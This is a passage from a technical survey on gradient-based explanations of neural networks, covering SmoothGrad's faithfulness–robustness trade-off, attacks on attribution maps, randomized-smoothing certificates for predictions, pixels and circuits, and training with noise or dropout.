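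The cost for a non-robust model depends on the definition of faithfulness. As Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out, the measure that Tan and Tian use is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Gradient matching is the squared distance between an explanation and the raw gradient:

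‖Φ(f, x) − ∇f(x)‖²

The raw gradient scores a perfect zero by definition, and any smoothing that changes the map scores worse. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* makes a similar comparison and also finds lower fidelity with heavier smoothing. Part of the loss of faithfulness therefore comes from using the raw gradient as the standard of correctness.

For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x), improving one of the two properties worsens the other. The table gives the variance of the averaged slope across inputs and its mean squared distance from the raw slope.

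| Noise level σ | Variance across inputs | Squared distance from raw slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 12.5 |

The same pattern holds for any function that is a sum of waves. More noise shrinks every wave in the gradient, so across all inputs the map varies less and lies further from the raw gradient.

The pattern can fail for functions that grow without limit. Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on simple formulas, including sums of cubes and of exponentials. For x³, the raw slope is 3x² and the averaged slope is 3x² + 3σ². Noise adds the same constant everywhere, so the explanation moves away from the gradient without becoming more stable. For eˣ, averaging multiplies the slope by exp(σ²/2), which increases both its distance from the gradient and its variation between inputs. They observed both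 effects in their experiments. A guarantee that smoothing always improves robustness therefore needs some restriction on the function. ReLU networks are less extreme, since their outputs grow at most linearly.

### Grainy maps and sharp transitions

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ask directly whether the grain in gradient maps is noise or a product of the network's structure. They measure grain by expected frequency (EF):

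EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

Here ω is spatial frequency, how rapidly the scores alternate from pixel to pixel, and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency. If 80% of the power is at 0.1 cycles per pixel and 20% is at 0.4, the expected frequency is 0.16. If the split changes to 90% and 10%, the expected frequency falls to 0.13.

The main theorem connects the grain in a gradient map with another kind of frequency, which describes how sharply the network's output changes as pixel values change. For data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values, the high-frequency part of the network's spectrum is proportional to the high-frequency part of its gradient map. The proof takes a single sharp transition in the network and approximates the image around it by a straight line. On this account, a gradient map is grainy because the network relies on abrupt changes.

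The theorem cannot apply to every function. The linear function x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + … has no sharp transitions, but its gradient alternates between 1 and −1, which is as grainy as a map can be. SmoothGrad returns the same map at any noise level. The theorem concerns trained networks and depends on an approximation from kernel theory, which treats a network as a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution where that approximation becomes counterintuitive.

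They tested the theory by changing the network's units. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, and averaging its output over Gaussian noise rounds the kink off. In practice they used a close approximation called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βx))

A large β makes the unit almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes the bend gentler. With β = 0.9, the output at x = 0 is 0.77 instead of 0, and the slope there is one half. The smoothing is then part of the network during training and at every prediction.

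The researchers trained simple convolutional networks on four image sets, with ten random seeds for each. They stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy, such as 60% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so that the networks performed about equally well. In every set, expected frequency rose with β on average, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the grain comes from the function the network learned, because the explanation method stayed the same.

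Mehrpanah and colleagues measure faithfulness by the explanation gap, which is the squared difference between the gradients of the network and its surrogate, summed over the training data. This is gradient matching again, so the raw gradient has a gap of zero. They estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency. In their scaled units, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency of a ReLU network's raw gradient from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For the network with β = 0.9, the raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed it by only 0.005. This network's unsmoothed map was therefore less grainy than the ReLU network's smoothed map.

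A small estimated gap is weak evidence that two explanations agree. Two maps that highlight different objects can have the same amount of grain, and their estimated gap would then be zero. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it explains the change in output from a reference image rather than the slope at the input.

Networks with smoothness built in also reached lower validation accuracy when the researchers removed the accuracy limit. This may be because sharp transitions help with classification, but ReLU networks also benefit from better-established ways of choosing their initial weights. The activation made less difference in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. A transformer with ReLU units had an expected frequency of 0.239, and one with GELU, a smoother unit, had 0.248, the reverse of the predicted order. As with any retraining,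 the clean gradient of a smoother network does not explain a ReLU network already in use.

Bansal and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that smoothing describes a different function. They compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with raw gradient maps of its robust counterpart, which has different weights and makes different errors. As the number of noisy samples rose from zero to 800, the similarity grew to about 1.4 times its original value. They warn that users could confuse the behaviour of the two networks. But we would expect some of this convergence even if both maps were faithful, because they explain the same photograph and adding samples reduces the random error that makes any two maps less alike.

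### When smoothing improves both measures

Yeh and colleagues reply that smoothing does not have to make an explanation less faithful. They argue that a map that changes much faster than the network's output must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. They prove that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps at the neighbouring points. They also give a condition under which smoothing lowers infidelity.

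Write Δ_x = f(x) − f(x − I) for the drop in output when a perturbation I changes the input x, and Δ_z for the drop at a neighbouring point z. The theorem uses two ratios. In each, the expectations run over the neighbours and perturbations, and each ratio takes its largest value over all x:

C₁ = E[(Δ_z − Δ_x)²] / E[(I·Φ(f, z) − Δ_x)²]

C₂ = E_I[(E_z[I·Φ(f, z) − Δ_x])²] / E[(I·Φ(f, z) − Δ_x)²]

C₁ is small if the network responds to I in much the same way at x and at its neighbours, while the neighbours' maps predict that response badly. C₂ is small if the bad predictions cancel, with some too high and others too low. The theorem states that

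infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the neighbouring maps

Smoothing is certain to beat that average if the factor is below 1. The paper requires C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but this is too loose because the denominator is negative for any C₁ above ¼. Replacing the denominator with (1 − √C₁)² fixes this and gives a valid bound for every C₁ below 1. In either version, the comparison is with the neighbours' average, so the raw map at a particular input can still be better than the smoothed one.

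Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of smoothing with a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which makes b look irrelevant. Yet raising b to 15.9 increases the output to 18. The gradient averaged over a very large region, about (0.5, 0.5), correctly predicts this increase. If b rises only to 11.95, the output stays at 16, as the raw gradient implies.

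Their experiments also used large perturbations. One comparison, on MNIST, replaced the whole image with a noisy blank one. SmoothGrad cut the raw gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Another comparison, on three datasets, removed square patches, up to 30 pixels wide on ImageNet, and used maps multiplied by the input. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15, so the paper's statement that SmoothGrad improved both measures in every case is slightly too strong. The researchers also gave each map its best overall scale before computing infidelity, so the results concern the relative sizes of the scores.

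Yeh and colleagues claim this gain only for modest smoothing. In these experiments, each pixel value in the noisy copies differed from the original image by at most 0.2.

A small human study gives another reason for caution. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one to rely only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from explanations which half of the image, the picture or the caption, a network used. They were right 47% of the time with the raw gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, even though SmoothGrad had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with a map computed to minimise infidelity when half the image disappears, which is the change the question was about.

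### The size of the change

The trade-off and the improvement can both occur because they concern changes of different sizes. Suppose a perturbation moves only feature i, by a small step h. The infidelity is

(h·Φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − h·eᵢ)])²

Dividing by h² and letting h approach zero gives (Φᵢ − ∂f/∂xᵢ)², and summing this over the features gives the gradient matching score. The raw gradient therefore scores better on infidelity when the changes are very small, as Yeh and colleagues also prove, but a smoothed map can score better when they are large.

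The theorem's condition fails for tiny perturbations, as it should, because the raw gradient at z already predicts Δ_z almost perfectly. The numerator and denominator of C₁ are then nearly equal, so C₁ is close to 1. But for the rippled line with σ = 0.1 and a step of 1, C₁ is below 0.005 and C₂ is below 0.004, so the theorem guarantees that the smoothed slope has less than half a percent of the neighbours' average infidelity.

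The rippled line makes the change of winner visible. At x = 0, the raw slope is 6 and the slope averaged with σ = 0.1 is 1. Each predicts the change in output for a given step:

| Step in x | True change | Raw slope predicts | Smoothed slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.0314 | 0.131 | 0.188 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 6 | 1 |

The raw slope is the better guide for steps of up to about 0.038, or three tenths of the ripple's wavelength, and the smoothed slope is better beyond that. The switch happens at the same step size when infidelity is averaged over all inputs. Neither slope is a good guide in the middle of the range. At a step of 0.1, the ripple cancels nearly all of the rise, but the smoothed slope doesn't reflect this because smoothing removed the ripple.

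A claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete without a scale of change. Sarpong and Commey see the tension as one between fidelity at a point and fidelity averaged over a chosen neighbourhood. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the formal definition of infidelity includes the distribution of perturbations. Some of the dispute is about vocabulary. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean gradient matching or low infidelity for large perturbations.

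The right scale depends on the user's task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about "what if" questions with robust ones. They suggest that an auditor needs to find small breaches of a rule, while someone extrapolating to new cases benefits more from the general trend. For example, a loan applicant who asks whether earning twice as much would have changed the decision learns little from the effect of one extra euro.

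### Choosing the noise level

The noise level sets the distance over which a SmoothGrad map averages the gradient. For the rippled line at x = 0, a noise level of 0.019 gives an averaged slope of 4.18, which predicts the true change over a step of 0.0314 almost exactly. For steps much shorter than the ripple's wavelength, the best noise level is roughly 0.6 times the step. There is no such rule for a photograph classifier, whose fluctuations have many wavelengths and directions.

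Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps of real classifiers are highly sensitive to the noise level σ and also vary with the number of samples. With σ fixed at 0.15, the pixel-by-pixel difference between maps from 50 and 800 samples was more than five times larger for the ordinary ResNet-50 than for the robust one. Taking more samples reduces this sampling error but does not help in choosing σ, because the average converges to a different map at each noise level.

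Dataset averages can conceal the problem: across the methods they tested, Bansal and colleagues found that changing a setting could greatly alter individual explanations while average accuracy scores hardly moved. Tuning σ until the maps look clean is no safer, because it selects a scale of change by appearance. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, including the perturbation distribution. For SmoothGrad, researchers would therefore publish σ with the map.

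## The view that noise should be part of the model

A smoothed explanation describes a surrogate when people make decisions with the original network f. If the bank scored every application with the smoothed function f_σ instead, the gradient of f_σ would be the input gradient of the model in use. Some researchers therefore put the noise in the model as well as in the explanation.

For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x), making the noise part of the model settles the dispute about the size of the change. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed function equals x to within a millionth, so a slope of 1 predicts its response to steps of both 0.001 and 1. But the bank cannot average over infinitely many noisy copies. If it uses 1,000 fixed draws, part of the ripple remains, and the slope of its model typically differs from 1 by about 0.1. SmoothGrad with the same 1,000 draws gives the slope of that model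 exactly.

The explanation also has to average the same quantity as the model. Many noisy classifiers take a vote, so their output depends on the share of noisy copies that f assigns to each class. SmoothGrad applied to f's class scores is not the gradient of that share. Stein's lemma supplies the right gradient for class c:

E[ε·1(f(x + ε) = c)] / σ²

where 1(…) equals 1 if the noisy copy receives class c and 0 otherwise.

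### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

Much of the motivation for noisy models comes from attacks on explanations. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for barely visible changes to an image that alter its attribution map as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. At each step, their program nudges every pixel value up or down, whichever makes the new map less like the original. After 300 steps, it keeps the most damaging image that still receives the original class. The attacker can lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, move the map's centre of mass, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. On 512 ImageNet photographs, this worked against the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute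 the fragility to the network's function, which consists of many nearly flat pieces, so a small step can cross into a piece with a very different gradient.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map they wanted. For a target map t, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖Φ(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

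The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps all the class probabilities unchanged. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the attribution map of a photograph of a cat. The experiments covered six explanation methods, with 100 images each, using the classifier VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, the output typically changed by about 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. Three other networks gave comparable results.

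When the explanation is the raw gradient, the manipulated map is the exact gradient at the altered image, not a miscalculation. The attacker has found a nearby input where the network's gradient really is cat-shaped. Making the network smoother might eliminate such inputs, but using a better explainer would not.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound that supports the same conclusion. For a network with SoftPlus units, the normalised gradients at two inputs with equal output differ by at most β·C·d, where β is the sharpness of the units, C depends on the weights, and d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps. As a defence, they compute the explanation with SoftPlus units and a β of about 1. This recovered the original maps and was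 more robust, even against an attacker who knew about the defence. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well, but it needs one pass per noisy copy. In both cases the ReLU network still makes the predictions, so the protected map describes a surrogate for that network.

Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions may not be enough to stabilize its explanations either. Tan and Tian proved that robust models give robust explanations, but the kind of robustness matters. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the gradient maps of two networks trained on MNIST and measured what share of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The share was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained against attacks on its predictions. Training directly against attacks on the maps raised it above 80%, but did not guarantee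 that the maps would withstand a cleverer attack.

### A majority vote with a guaranteed radius

Randomized smoothing provides such guarantees for predictions. A certificate is a proof, often holding with a stated confidence, that an output cannot change within a given distance of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of the input:

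g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, not an attribution method, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that distance by changing one value by 82 brightness steps out of 255, or a hundred values by 8 steps each.

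The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers with the same vote shares at x, which is the one whose winning share drops most under the shift. With two classes, this classifier has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift. A shift of length d lowers its winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.2 leaves 68% and a shift of 0.32 leaves 50%, where the vote can flip. No other classifier's share drops further, so the radius holds for any f, however large or irregular. It is also the largest radius that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone.

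More noise increases R only if the votes remain one-sided. If doubling σ to 0.5 reduced p_A to 0.74 and raised p_B to 0.26, R would still be 0.32. Cohen and colleagues report this trade-off on ImageNet using certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, at the radii where this σ did best |
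|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so a program estimates them from samples and uses a lower confidence bound for p_A. This limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same class, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, and R cannot exceed 1.5σ when p_B is set to 1 − p_A. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit is 3.8σ.

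### Votes on pixels

The argument applies to any yes-or-no event under Gaussian noise, such as "f assigns the class cat" or "this pixel ranks in the top tenth of the attribution map". Certificates for explanations rely on replacing the first kind of event with the second.

Levine and colleagues first tried to certify a version of SmoothGrad that averages absolute gradients, scaled so that the largest is 1. With the usual 50 samples, the estimate for each pixel of an ImageNet photograph has an error margin of 0.395, so two pixels would have to differ by 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their order to be certain. With 8,192 samples the margin falls to 0.031, but the certificates were still too weak to be useful. They therefore introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the top-ranked pixels of each noisy map to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. A pixel's final score is the share of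 noisy copies in which it ranked among the top pixels.

The certificate concerns the K highest-scoring pixels. At least i of them stay in the top K after any change of length ρ or less if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ s_(2K−i)

where s_i is the i-th highest score. With K = 10 and i = 8, the eighth pixel has to stay ahead of the twelfth. If σ is 0.15, ρ is 0.03 and the eighth pixel scores 0.80, the twelfth may score at most 0.67, or 0.60 after allowing for the sampling error with 8,192 copies. The factor of 2 is there because an attacker might lower one pixel's share while raising the other's.

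Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful certificates on ImageNet for changes of length 0.03. In an attack on CIFAR-10 images, a slightly relaxed version was much more stable than SmoothGrad, but only about as stable as an average of squared gradients, for which the same theory gives no useful certificate. The lack of a useful certificate is therefore weak evidence that a map is unstable.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. It treats attribution as segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of an image a label. A pixel is "important" if it ranks in the top K% of the map and "unimportant" otherwise. If more than a share τ of the noisy maps give a pixel the same label, the pixel receives that label. Otherwise the method abstains. Every labelled pixel has a certified radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.10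 at the paper's settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, with 99.9% confidence from 100 noisy copies per image.

The study compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. In maps computed at the input, almost no pixels could be certified for the raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or the gradient multiplied by the input. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Coarser maps from the network's last spatial layer were easier to certify for every method.

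These shares depend heavily on K. Suppose a method ranked the pixels at random for each noisy copy. With K = 5%, each pixel would miss the top group in 95% of the copies, and with enough samples every pixel would be certified unimportant. With K = 50%, no pixel would be certified either way. The share certified as important is therefore more informative than the total certified share.

The guarantee is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues state. They write that a certified label stays the same throughout the radius, but the vote shares prove only that it cannot turn into its opposite. A pixel that barely passes the 75% threshold may have a share of only 63% after a shift of 0.05, so the method would abstain if rerun on the shifted input.

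### Guarantees about added features

Gaussian noise suits small changes to pixel values but is less suited to explanations that select a set of features. The natural test of such an explanation is to hide the other features and check whether the prediction stays the same. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* instead uses random deletion to guarantee stability when features are added to the selected set. Its smoothed classifier keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the class probabilities over many such draws.

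Revealing one feature makes a difference only in the draws that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Since a class probability lies between 0 and 1, the average can move by at most λ. The leading class could fall by λ per feature while the runner-up rises by λ, so the prediction is safe for up to

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

added features, where p_A and p_B are now the average probabilities of the top two classes. With λ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 1.6, which guarantees one extra feature. Even complete certainty would guarantee only two. For λ above one half, the method cannot guarantee any.

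In the experiments, each photograph had 64 patches as its features. A structured noise distribution made the average exact with only 64 passes through the network, so these certificates have no sampling error. They are conservative, however, since attacks on the same kind of explanation often failed to change the prediction until they had added up to half of the patches. Lower values of λ also reduced accuracy, more for ResNet-50 than for transformers.

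Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that a key limitation of these guarantees is that they apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. This doesn't matter if people deploy the smoothed classifier, but its accuracy may be too low for most to want to. The paper's alternative leaves the network unchanged. It adds random sets of up to r features to the explanation and measures how often the prediction stays the same, which the paper calls the stability rate. About 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points at 90% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

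This guarantee covers typical additions. Jin and colleagues also offer a test of "hard" stability, which requires every sampled addition to preserve the prediction. If all 22 of 22 sampled additions do so, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most a tenth of all additions would change the prediction. For an image with 196 patches, a quarter of them selected, there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three patches. An attacker needs only one addition that changes the prediction, and this bound allows for as many as 53,000.

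They also found that mild smoothing, with λ of one half or more, generally made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy. Their experiments are better evidence for this than their theorem, which shows that smoothing shrinks a bound on the instability by a factor of λ if the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed. Smoothing can shrink that distance too. For example, if the score is a plain sum of feature contributions and the boundary is at zero, smoothing multiplies everything by λ and changes no predictions.

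### Votes on the parts of a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a discovery algorithm on a set of examples, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the voting idea to this problem. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. The noise affects only the explainer, so the circuit still describes the network in use.

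The certificate covers up to r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where r is the largest whole number with

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

This is because each run has probability pʳ of deleting all r affected examples, in which case the edits make no difference. The edits can therefore shift a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ, which leaves it at one half or more. With the default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Anani and colleagues reach radii of up to 59 on larger sets of examples, which requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in every run.

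They claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged under any such edits, but this is too strong. After one edit, a component with a share of 0.96 could fall to 0.56 and drop out of the recomputed circuit, and another that had just missed the threshold could enter. As with pixels, the proof rules out only a switch from being certified as in the circuit to being certified as out of it, or the reverse.

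On ImageNet, the certified circuits of a ResNet-101 were 95% accurate with 34% of the components, while uncertified ones were 83% accurate with 70%. For three language tasks on GPT-2 Small, certification kept accuracy at 100% and removed 38% to 75% of the connections in the uncertified circuits. Storing intermediate results kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of one run of the discovery algorithm.

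The image results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would be 100% accurate on crocodiles. The full network was only 78% accurate on the same ImageNet test. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, it was 7% accurate, while the certified circuits were 94% accurate. A faithful circuit would have reproduced the network's mistakes. The circuits may well capture what images in a class have in common, but they do not behave like the full network.

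A certificate can in principle guarantee faithfulness itself. Anani and colleagues describe concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that uses exact verification to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. So far, this approach works only for small networks and simple image datasets.

### Images drawn by following the gradient

Adding noise to a model also changes how its gradients look. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) started from a photograph and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the score of another class. With an ordinary network, the result looked like a grainy version of the original, but with a smoothed ResNet-50 (σ = 0.5, 20 noisy copies per step), recognisable features of the target class appeared. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned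 and had already seen them in networks trained to resist attacks. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) likewise argues that clearer gradient maps are a general property of robust networks.

At a noise level of σ = 1.00, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments of the object across the image. This fits the idea that averaging over a wider region removes finer structure from the function.

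Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of the average class score before its conversion into probabilities, which SmoothGrad estimates accurately. The pictures therefore show a real property of the smoothed model. But they aren't evidence that its gradients are more faithful than the ordinary network's, because the ordinary network's grainy changes also raise the score they were computed to raise. The base network had also learned from noisy images, which may account for part of the difference.

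### The cost in accuracy and computation

With enough noise, a class can lose the vote on every input. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 10 in the space of inputs, surrounded by other classes. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.12 moves an image a distance of about 6.7, and noise with σ = 1.00 moves it about 55. Almost all noisy copies of the ball's central image stay inside the ball at the lower noise level, but almost none do at the higher level, so the class loses the vote even at its centre.

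In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove that bounded decision regions shrink in this way and eventually vanish. They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using networks trained at the same noise level as the vote. When σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on the best class fell from 92% to 68%. Networks trained without noise did much worse. On ImageNet, smoothing one of them with σ = 0.25 cut the accuracy of the median class from 78% to 10%.

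Averages over successful cases can hide this. Among correctly classified images, the mean certified radius rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. When errors were counted as a radius of zero, the mean peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. A bank that adopted a smoothed model could give exact and stable explanations of decisions that had become worse, especially for unusual groups of applicants.

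Each prediction also takes many passes through the network, and each certified explanation takes many runs of the explainer. Anani and colleagues limited their comparison to 100 images for this reason. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure, to get cleaner votes, can invalidate the certificate. In its one-dimensional example with σ = 1, a filter keeps only copies that the classifier labels with more than 90% confidence. At x = −0.1, the winning class has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of copies that survive also changes as the input moves. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error and gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in this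 example.

### A certified map can still be wrong

Certification, like other measures of stability, can give a high score to an uninformative explanation. A constant map earns a perfect certificate at any radius because it is the same for every noisy copy of the input. Anani and colleagues found that, at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns, which made them the most certifiable methods there. When the researchers arranged four photographs in a grid and measured how much of the certified area fell on the one that showed the class in question, these two methods did no better than chance.

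A certified map can also be wrong about the smoothed model. One example is the function x₁ + z(x₂), where z is a fine zigzag whose slope alternates between 3 and −3. The second feature has the steeper slope in every noisy copy of the input, so Sparsified SmoothGrad with one top feature returns (0, 1). Because the top feature is always the same, the certificate holds at any distance with unlimited samples. But if the zigzags are much narrower than the noise, they cancel in the smoothed function, whose gradient is almost exactly (1, 0). The certified map therefore attributes the output entirely to a feature that barely affects the smoothed model. Ordinary SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the slopes, so it correctly identifies the first feature.

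## Networks trained with noise or dropout

A smoothed classifier averages over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. Adding noise only during training requires less computation per prediction, because the finished network runs once per input, without noise. Its raw input gradient is the exact gradient of the network in use. Whether that gradient is easier to interpret depends on how the noise changed the function the network learned.

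### Noise as a penalty on the input gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that a little input noise acts like a penalty on steep gradients. Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y(x) − t)². Each training input receives fresh noise ε with standard deviation σ. For small noise,

y(x + ε) ≈ y + Σᵢ εᵢ·∂y/∂xᵢ + ½·Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ·∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

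Put this into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single εᵢ vanish, and εᵢ² averages to σ², which leaves

½(y − t)² + (σ²/2)·Σᵢ [(∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t)·∂²y/∂xᵢ²]

Bishop's version has an extra factor of ½ in the last term, which makes no difference to his argument. He drops that term because, at the minimum, a flexible enough network gives nearly the average target for each input. The average of y − t is then of order σ², and multiplying it by σ² makes it negligible. What remains is the ordinary error plus

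(σ²/2)·‖∇y(x)‖²

The penalty is therefore proportional to the squared length of the raw gradient map.

The match is less close than this last step suggests, because the dropped term, though tiny at the solution, affects where the solution lies. Suppose the targets follow the rippled line x + 0.1·sin(50x), the inputs are spread evenly over a long range, and σ is 0.01. The best output for a noisy input is the average target of the clean inputs that could have produced it. A network trained with noise therefore learns a smoothed version of the targets, in which the ripple's amplitude is 12% lower. Minimising the penalised error lowers it by 20%. The penalty acts in the same direction as the noise it replaces, but in this example it is about twice as strong.

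For a yes-or-no classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy error, Bishop's penalty is (σ²/2)·‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Attribution maps more often use the gradient of the score a, before its conversion into a probability. Since ∇p = p(1 − p)·∇a, the same penalty becomes

(σ²/2)·p(1 − p)·‖∇a‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Small training noise therefore shortens score gradients much less for inputs that the network classifies confidently.

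### Dropout as an adaptive penalty

Dropout gives a similar penalty, but one that depends on which features are present. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. In their version of dropout, each feature becomes zero with probability δ, and the surviving values are divided by 1 − δ to keep the average unchanged. For logistic regression with weights β, the penalty is approximately

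½·δ/(1 − δ)·Σᵢⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·xᵢⱼ²·βⱼ²

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of training example i. With Gaussian noise, the corresponding penalty is ½·σ²·‖β‖²·Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which charges for a weight even in examples where its feature is absent. Dropout charges nothing for those examples. With δ = 0.5 and a weight of 2, a feature with the value 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if the prediction is a coin toss, about 0.02 if it is 99% confident, and nothing if the feature is zero.

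With dropout, a rare but decisive word in a document can therefore keep a large weight. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. In a linear model, the weights are the input gradient of the score, so the two kinds of training produce different attribution maps.

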